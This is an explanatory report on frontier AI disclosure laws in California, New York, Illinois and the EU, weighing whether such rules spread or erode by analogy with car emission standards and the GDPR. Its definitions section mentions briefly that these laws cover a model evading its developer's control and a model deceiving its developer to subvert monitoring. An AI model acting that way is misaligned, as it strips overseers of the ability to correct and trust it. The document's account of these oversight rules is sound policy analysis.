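# Frontier AI disclosure rules: the California effect and the race to the bottom

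## What frontier AI disclosure rules require

Frontier AI disclosure rules are laws that require companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the public or a government authority how they manage severe risks from those models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules, and it is unclear whether they will spread or erode. In some fields, the stricter rule of a large market has spread to other places. Political scientists call this the California effect, or the Brussels effect when the large market is the European Union, and the standard example is California's limits on car emissions. In other fields, governments have weakened their rules to attract or keep firms, which is called a race to the bottom. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI law in September 2025, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future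 of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies' threats to leave, worries about competitiveness, and lobbying for a single federal law that would displace the state ones all work against the spread of these rules.

As of December 2026, only two of the four regimes apply. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The European duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois delays its main duties for another year.

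### Who the rules cover

The three state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. They are the California statute, copied in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as the bill SB 315. Each law defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so further work on an older model can push it over the threshold.

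A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. In all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking the disclosure duties. A start-up funded by investors rather than revenue can therefore train a model above the threshold without facing these penalties if it breaks its disclosure duties.

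None of the statutes names a company or a model, and developers often don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate who is covered. New York and Illinois will reduce this uncertainty by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and their contacts, and by requiring the responsible office in each state to publish a list of those that have filed.

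The risk at issue is narrow. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
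- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The laws also exclude information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. They do not cover discrimination, fraud against individual consumers or harm to children using chatbots unless these reach the scale and form the laws require.

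The EU's AI Act uses different terms, regulating "providers" of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Standard Intelligence gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

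### Frameworks, reports and audits

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The state laws list ten subjects for it. Among other things, a large developer must explain:

- which thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, and which safeguards it applies in response;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
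- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model, from theft or tampering;
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight.

The laws let each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards but require it to keep to them. A large developer that departs from its own framework is liable to the same civil penalty as one that never publishes a framework. It may revise the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and none of the three laws forbids a weaker version. What a developer must do therefore depends a good deal on what it chooses to write. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and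 Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" each one.

The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice before the laws were passed, though the frameworks' content was uneven. A framework on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that the company published it because of a law, which limits what it can show about the spread of these rules.

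The EU's AI Act goes further than American state laws, none of which directly requires companies to mitigate risks. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply or show it in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations.

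Under that chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company must do the following before it places a model on the market:

1. identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model;
2. analyse each of them, partly by testing the model;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that its framework states and justifies;
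4. if they are not, add safeguards and assess the model again.

The signatory must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The state laws require no such forecast. But the signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, so the European system shares some of the American reliance on the developer's judgement.

A model report covers a single model, while a framework covers the whole company. The state laws call it a transparency report and require it before or at release. A smaller frontier developer need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under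 its framework. A system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. In Europe, developers send the equivalent report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

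Incident reports go to an authority and are not public. The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that hurts nobody is not reportable under these definitions, which is surprising because the frameworks must devote so much space to preventing such thefts.

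California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The European Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP.

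Large developers in the three states must also send the authorities confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to it.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor receives unredacted versions of what the developer has published, assesses its internal controls and lists material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit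 checks whether a company did what it promised rather than whether its model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass it easily. The nearest European counterpart is a self-assessment in which signatories of the Code review the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it, at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market.

### The four regimes compared

The table gives the rules as of December 2026. New York's row reflects the amendments its governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the Illinois penalties, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the EU duty to publish a summary of training content.

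| Regime and text | Who is covered | What must be published | What goes to an authority in confidence | Incident deadlines | Audits | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: GovBuddy | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework (large developers); model report at each release | Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers); incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
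| New York, RAISE Act as amended: New York State Senate | Same thresholds as California | Same documents, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315: Illinois General Assembly | Same thresholds as California | Same documents, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly, by an independent third party | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
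| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice: Samwald and colleagues, European Commission | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | Summary of training content | Unredacted framework, model report and incident reports, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code | Yearly self-assessment; the Code also provides for external evaluations | Commission can demand information or access and recall models; the Act also provides for fines | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

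The American fines are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer exactly at the revenue threshold, and the largest developers earn many times more than the threshold. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. A large company may worry less about the fine than about publicity and the risk that a false statement brings other legal trouble.

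The rules also differ in how easily they can be changed. New York has set up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the RAISE Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them. Unlike the RAISE Act, the California and Illinois laws protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for those reports.

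### Spread and preemption

A rule can spread de facto or de jure. De facto spread occurs when firms apply one market's rule everywhere although no other law requires it. A clear case would be a developer that adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for its whole business and alerted authorities in states with no reporting law. De jure spread occurs when other governments adopt the rule as law. The shared definitions in the three state statutes look like de jure spread, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". Evidence of de facto spread comes from company conduct, while evidence of de jure spread comes from statutes. Either can occur without the other, since firms may follow a rule everywhere even if no second legislature copies it, and a legislature may copy a rule that firms were already meeting.

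Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, and the effect depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, it would bind developers in every state, but New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. A ceiling would void those shorter deadlines. State laws can also be floors or ceilings for local rules, and the California and Illinois laws are both ceilings. California's overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

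California's statute provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also allow for a federal standard that doesn't preempt state law. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that meets the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole Act, but only if the rule also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

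## The view that large markets pull standards up

Much of the confidence that California's AI rules will spread comes from the history of its car emission rules, where federal law preempted every state except California. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, generalized from that history in *Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) and coined the term "California effect". He argued that trade can push governments to strengthen consumer and environmental protection when the largest and richest markets are also strict, contrary to a common fear at the time that open trade would weaken it. A company that wants to sell in those markets has to design its product to meet their rules. Once it has paid for that, it has less reason to fight the same rules at home and some reason to welcome them, because its competitors would have to pay as well.

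### How California's car standards spread

In *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (Fox, 2018), Vogel says that California enacted the country's first car emission standards in the early 1960s because of conditions in Los Angeles. Carmakers feared that every state would set its own standards. In 1965 a federal health official told a Senate subcommittee that a manufacturer would go mad trying to design for different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania. The testimony appears in *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, a history of the legislation by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

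By 1967 several states were preparing to follow California, and the carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard. Congress barred the states from setting their own standards, but California's delegation won an exception. The federal government had to waive the ban for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The Senate committee thought the carmakers could manage this because they faced "only one potential variation" from the national rule.

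The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now grants the waivers and has little discretion to refuse them. California must first find that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse a waiver only if that finding is arbitrary, if California doesn't need separate standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the Clean Air Act's terms for vehicle rules.

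Ten years later Congress let other states copy California. Many of them were missing federal clean-air deadlines and wanted to cut pollution from new cars. A state that did so had to adopt standards identical to California's and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. The House committee saw no undue burden in this, since carmakers had to build cars to the California standard anyway. In 1990 Congress also barred the copying states from doing anything that would force companies to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one. A federal appeals court later observed that the carmakers, who had sought a single standard for fear of facing 51, ended up with two.

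The carmakers came to accept California's standards because of that bargain. They had failed to get a single national rule, but the law limited how many versions of a car they had to build and gave them time to prepare. When another state copied California's standards, they could sell the cars they already made for California there too.

Other states began copying California in large numbers after it introduced its low-emission-vehicle programme in 1990. This is the main California standard that other states have adopted, and the National Academies credit it with helping to define later federal standards. By January 1992, eleven north-eastern states and the District of Columbia had agreed to adopt California's limits. Together with California, they made up more than 40% of the American car market (Feeney, 1992, *US states adopt cleaner air rules*). An analyst at the Sierra Club, an environmental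 group, predicted that companies would soon have to build every car to the California standard, but a campaigner's forecast is weak evidence of what carmakers then did. The bloc lasted, however. The Stanford University publication *& the West* counted eighteen states and the District of Columbia following California, with almost 40% of the national market, and a count from September 2026 gives seventeen states.

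Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than when emissions standards began in 1967. That drop reflects both federal and state rules, so California's contribution can't be determined from it. The catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas, is better evidence of the state's influence. California's early use of its authority is a major reason converters are now standard equipment, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

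Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, studied car exports from developing countries and found evidence consistent with trading up, in which countries that export to markets with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves.

The evidence is weaker outside the car industry. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used state data from 1977 to 1994 to test whether California also led other states in overall spending on pollution control, and found that it played at best a minor role. This is compatible with the evidence on cars. Carmakers sell one design in many states, so a rule in one state can affect the cars sold in others. A filter on a factory chimney cleans the air around that factory, and its owner gains nothing by fitting the same filter to a plant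 in a state that doesn't require it. The California effect therefore depends on something that links a firm's conduct in one place to its conduct elsewhere.

### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the European Union sets rules for much of the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation. She identified five conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot move, and non-divisibility. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and gives people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer the data that companies hold about them, is a good test of her argument.

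The market has to be large enough that firms would rather comply than leave. In Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford described the EU as a market of over 500 million relatively wealthy consumers, a figure that includes Britain, and said that few companies could afford to abandon it. The GDPR supports this claim for large companies, since the big technology companies stayed in Europe when the law took effect. A few American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers, but they earned little in Europe.

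Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. The GDPR easily meets this condition on paper, since regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. In practice, much of the supervision of the American platforms fell to the Irish regulator, which drew heavy criticism for its slow pace in the early years.

The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, or firms would have no higher standard to apply abroad. Bradford pointed to broad support for protective regulation among European voters and parties of both left and right. The GDPR meets the strictness condition, because the United States had no general federal privacy law when the GDPR took effect.

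A rule also works better when its target cannot leave. Financial rules are easier to escape because capital can move to another country when regulation becomes burdensome, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company handling their data is based, so a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

Non-divisibility is the most important condition in the theory because it explains why a firm would obey the strict market's rule in other markets too. The first four conditions explain only why the firm obeys it in the strict market. A firm will follow the strictest rule everywhere when that costs less than meeting different rules in different places. The reason may be technical, as with a production line that is expensive to split, or legal or commercial.

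The GDPR's record here is mixed. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide, including the rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. That spring, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR, to contracts with its American parent. It said it would still offer the same privacy controls everywhere.

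Both companies faced the same market, regulators and legal text, and both could tell where their users lived, so each chose how far to divide its services by location. Facebook offered the on-screen settings to more users than had the right to complain to a European regulator. A company can therefore extend the visible part of a rule to users abroad without extending the enforceable part, so "the GDPR went global" is too simple a description of what firms did.

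Other governments copied the law more fully. California adopted data protection laws similar to the GDPR. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law gives Chinese citizens comparable protection against private companies, though none against the state. Some large technology companies began to argue for a US federal equivalent.

### When a firm keeps one version

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) recast Bradford's conditions as two decisions by a firm that faces a new rule. The firm first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a second, non-compliant version for other places. The rule spreads de facto only when the firm stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

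The second decision depends on a comparison of costs, which can be written as an inequality. The firm keeps one version when

D > q × (c + r)

where:

- D is the yearly cost of running a second version, including separate design, testing, paperwork and stock;
- q is the number of units the firm sells where the strict rule does not apply;
- c is the extra cost of making each of those units compliant;
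- r is the revenue the firm loses on each of them, on average, because the compliant product is dearer or works less well.

The cost of complying in the strict market does not appear because the firm pays it either way. The last term, r, can also be negative, because the firm gains revenue by selling the compliant version elsewhere if customers there treat compliance as a sign of quality.

An imaginary carmaker sells a million cars a year. Cleaner exhaust equipment costs $150 a car, and the company loses another $20 of revenue on each clean car it sells in states that don't require one. Offering a second version costs $120 million a year.

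| | California alone has the rule | Other states have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold under the strict rule | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Cars sold elsewhere (q) | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Cost of complying everywhere, q × $170 | $153 million | $102 million |
| Cost of a second version (D) | $120 million | $120 million |
| Cheaper choice | Two versions | One version |

When California acts alone, the carmaker builds two versions. Once enough other states copy the rule, it builds only the clean one, and buyers in the remaining states get clean cars that no law there requires. With these numbers, the carmaker switches when the strict states account for just under 30% of sales. De jure spread can therefore cause de facto spread, so the right to copy California's standards also mattered for states that never used it.

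By the same arithmetic, if the rule required an electric drivetrain that added $3,000 to the cost of each car, the company would keep two versions until the strict states made up about 96% of its sales. A strict rule spreads through the market only if it is cheap to extend, so the most demanding rules are often the least likely to spread this way.

### A forecast for AI, made before the laws

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. It was based on the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, which placed its main duties on "high-risk" uses such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The draft contained no special duties for general-purpose models, though Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add some. No American state had a frontier disclosure rule yet. Their conclusions show what the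 theory implied before anyone knew the outcome, but they are not a forecast about the laws that now exist.

They expected parts of the Act to spread in both ways. De facto spread seemed most likely where large multinational firms dominated the market and where compliance meant changing a product early in its development, because the firm would otherwise have to develop two versions from that point on. The duties that best fitted this description were those on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. De facto spread seemed least likely for products built for national markets, such as credit scoring and many government systems.

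Compliance costs did not look prohibitive. The Commission estimated that the Act would add 6% to 10% to investment in developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Much of this is a one-off expense, so extending compliance to another country would often cost less than complying in the first.

By contrast, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the draft Act's transparency duties to have only a very weak effect abroad. These duties required companies to tell people that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at generated images. A company can show such a notice to European users and switch it off for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung saw some chance that a company would keep the notice everywhere, if customers came to value it or if removing it began to look dishonest.

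This result counts against expecting frontier disclosure rules to spread, since they are also transparency rules, but a label on a chatbot differs from a published account of how a company manages risk. A closer comparison in the same work is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to explain how they moderate content and target advertising. Siegmann and Anderljung thought those disclosures could spread unless they revealed something that would seriously harm the company. In their example, if Google had to publish its search model in full, websites could use it to raise their rankings, and Google might respond by using one algorithm in Europe and another everywhere else.

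The frontier laws largely avoid that problem by letting developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. A safety framework also covers the whole company, so its cost hardly grows with the number of places where the company applies it. On this theory one would expect:

- the large developers to stay in California and the EU, because the markets are too valuable to leave;
- one framework and one set of risk assessments for each developer, applied wherever it operates;
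- little de facto spread of confidential filings and incident reports, because the duty to make them ends with the office that receives them, and a developer saves money by not sending them to anyone else.

If a developer withheld its models from California, or tested them less carefully for customers in states without a disclosure law, that would count against the theory.

One of Bradford's conditions is that rules must be stricter than what firms would otherwise do. This is in doubt because the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Duties that were new to them, such as reporting the risks of models they use only internally, would provide better evidence of the laws' effect.

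Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels for de jure spread. A government may copy a rule because it looks like a good blueprint. It may encounter the rule in international negotiations or standards bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the rule so that local competitors bear the same cost. Finally, the strict jurisdiction may use trade terms to demand that the other government adopt it. They doubted that EU rules would reach American federal law directly and thought the states, especially California, were a more likely route. If several states adopted similar rules, companies might ask Congress for a national version, as had happened with much environmental law.

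The American part of that sequence has begun. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's rapid alignment with California a "Sacramento Effect", and Illinois has since followed. Shadid (2025) writes in *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* that California's lawmakers were betting that companies that comply there would have to adopt similar standards nationwide. Shadid was less sure, because a model trained in California can be in use worldwide within minutes, which makes differences between state rules more disruptive than they were for cars. Under Bradford's theory, that disruption would help strict rules spread, because the more it costs a company to treat each state differently, the stronger its reason to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

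### What happened to California's waivers

A serious weakness of the emissions precedent is that California could lead on cars only because federal law allowed it to, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump took much of that permission away. The EPA had granted California more than 100 waivers over about six decades, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*. Trump had already announced in 2019 that he was revoking the state's authority over car emissions, but the EPA reinstated it in 2022.

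The second attempt went through Congress, which used the Congressional Review Act. The act lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority, whereas most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. On 12 June 2025 Trump signed three resolutions, each cancelling a waiver that the EPA had granted under President Biden. One waiver had let California phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035, another had let it require a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and the third had covered its newer limits on nitrogen oxides (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

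Whether Congress could do this depends on whether a waiver is a rule or an order. The Act covers rules, which apply generally, but not orders, which decide a particular case. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the states argued in their complaint that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not cover these waivers. The administration answered in court that "California lost a vote in Congress," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

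At a hearing in February 2026, the judge seemed unconvinced by either side. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reported that he called California's argument legally untested but also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted. The case was still pending in November 2026. Opponents of the waivers have also won two procedural rulings. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that fuel producers may challenge the 2022 reinstatement in court. In July 2026 an appeals court held that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers were entitled to join California's case, which they had asked to do as defendants.

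In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and garden equipment, after relabelling them as rules. It had granted them between 2009 and 2024. This time, before Congress voted, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. Her order of 2 September told the EPA to restore the earlier position as far as it could. *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026) reports that the EPA had said for decades that the waivers were not rules, which Howell found "irreconcilable" with its new view.

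Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that repeal would have barred California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions and made it hard for a later president to restore the power. The Senate had planned to vote in September but never did, and has in effect run out of time under its own rules. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked an appeals court on 4 November to overturn Howell's ruling. California has lost the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025 and kept the four that the EPA sent to Congress in 2026, but both disputes are still in the courts.

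The carmakers' lobbying fits the cost inequality well. Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied in 2025 for relief from California's rules, after the industry had worked under two standards for decades. An exhaust standard added a modest amount to the cost of each car, but a ban on new petrol cars would have changed what carmakers could sell in the states that followed California, and they could not cheaply follow it nationwide.

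This damages the case for AI less, because California's AI law needed no waiver to take effect. Federal law bars states from setting their own car standards by default, and California's rules fall when it loses its waiver. Congress could override a state AI law only by passing a preemption statute, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. New York's and Illinois's AI laws would also survive if California repealed its own, whereas another state may enforce California's car standards only if California holds a waiver for them. The 2025 resolutions therefore also affected the states that had adopted the cancelled rules.

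But federal permission also kept the car rules uniform. A state that adopted California's rules had to copy them exactly and could not force companies to build a third vehicle. AI has no such arrangement, so states can change whatever they like when they regulate frontier AI, as Illinois did when it added a yearly audit.

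## The view that competition between jurisdictions pulls standards down

A state can weaken another state's rule as well as add to it. On this view, governments have a standing reason to weaken rules because they compete for companies and for the jobs and taxes that companies bring. A government that stays strict while others relax risks losing business to them, so each relaxes a little, and all may end up with weaker protection than they would have chosen together. This theory starts from governments' need to attract companies, unlike Vogel's and Bradford's theories, which start from companies' need for customers.

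### From company law to pollution

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave the argument its best-known form in a 1974 article about Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs what its managers owe its shareholders. The state collects fees from the companies it attracts, and managers have a large say in where a company incorporates. According to Ahdieh (2012), Cary saw a "race for the bottom" in which states gave shareholders less and less protection against managers who abuse their power. He blamed the practice of leaving company law to the states.

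Ralph Winter, another legal scholar, replied in 1977 that the same competition produces the law shareholders want. If a state let managers cheat investors, investors would pay less for shares in companies incorporated there, so managers would have a reason to choose a state with better law. Delaware would be popular under either account, so its popularity can't settle the dispute. Most companies that don't choose Delaware stay incorporated in their home state, which suggests that few other states attract companies from elsewhere.

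A company can change its legal home by filing papers, without moving any employees. Escaping a pollution rule is harder, because the company has to build its next factory somewhere else. Legal scholars still applied the race-to-the-bottom argument to pollution. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, recalled that the argument was accepted wisdom among legal academics when he was a student, and it became one of the main justifications for federal minimum standards.

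In a hypothetical example of this logic, two states, A and B, compete for factories worth 10 points in wages and taxes. The factories split evenly if both states have the same rule, but they all go to the state with the weaker rule if the rules differ. A strict rule gives a state's residents cleaner air worth 4 points.

| | B stays strict | B weakens its rule |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
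| A weakens its rule | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If state B stays strict, state A gets 9 points by staying strict and 10 by weakening its rule. If B weakens its rule, A gets 4 points by staying strict and 5 by weakening its own. A therefore does better by weakening its rule whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 5 points when they could have had 9. Each state still has half the factories, so the rules have weakened without any factory moving. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a federal minimum standard would solve it by preventing both states from adopting the weaker rule.

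The result depends on how mobile the factories are. Suppose only a share m of a state's factories would leave for a state with a weaker rule. A state that weakens its rule then gains 5m points, or avoids losing them, but gives up 4, so weakening helps only if m is above 0.8. If half the factories would move, both states do better by staying strict.

### Revesz's reply and his critics

Richard Revesz, then a law professor at New York University, had criticized this reasoning in a 1992 article. He argued that a state setting environmental standards is in effect selling companies the right to locate there, and that competition between sellers is usually good for society. He saw no clear reason why this case should be different.

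He relied on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which jurisdictions compete for capital by setting a tax rate and an environmental standard. More capital raises residents' wages, but residents give up some tax revenue or clean air to attract it. Competition pushes the tax down until it just covers the public services that the capital uses, such as police and fire protection. Each jurisdiction then sets its standard at the point where residents value one more unit of environmental quality as much as the wages it would cost them. Oates and Schwab showed that this is the best outcome for society. In their model, a state with dirtier air may simply have residents who care more about wages.

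Revesz accepted that states sometimes behave strategically, as they do in the table, and that this can leave standards too lax. But he thought it could just as easily leave them too strict. A company with enough market power can extract a lax standard from a state, while a state with market power can impose an excessively strict one on companies. The right remedy for standards that are too strict would be a federal maximum. He also doubted that federal minimums would end a real race to the bottom, because states that could no longer compete on environmental rules could still cut taxes or relax other rules.

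By 1997 four critics had answered Revesz. Daniel Esty objected that states are unlike sellers in a perfectly competitive market, because a state that lowers its standards slightly may gain more in investment than it loses in environmental quality. Revesz replied that this could be true only if standards had been too strict to begin with. Kirsten Engel also rejected the assumption of perfect competition. She conceded that the direction of the error is hard to predict, but thought this mattered less for policy than Revesz did. Peter Swire distinguished a race to laxity, in which rules get looser, from a race to undesirable results, in which people end up worse off. Evidence that a government has loosened a rule shows only a race to laxity.

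Esty also argued that politicians systematically undervalue environmental benefits. Revesz treated this as a different problem that Congress might have as well as the states.

His defence of competition is much weaker for frontier AI than for most pollution, because he made an exception for pollution that crosses state lines. In that case, he wrote, the state that produces the pollution gets the jobs without bearing all the harm, and federal regulation has a compelling justification. He contrasted this with drinking water, where the effects are almost entirely local. The catastrophes that the frontier laws cover, such as the release of a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, could hurt people far from the state where the developer works. A state that relaxed its rules to please a developer would bear only part of the added risk.

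### What researchers found

States that copy one another's standards could be raising or lowering them, so researchers check whether states respond differently to laxer and stricter competitors. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its standards when its competitors' standards are laxer, but would not tighten them when its competitors' standards are stricter.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested for this pattern in states' yearly enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way the theory predicts. Other studies had found races to the bottom, races to the top, or both. In a conference paper, Konisky suggested that the results were mixed because researchers had assumed that all states respond to competition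 in the same way, when a state's size, growth and capital mobility might all matter.

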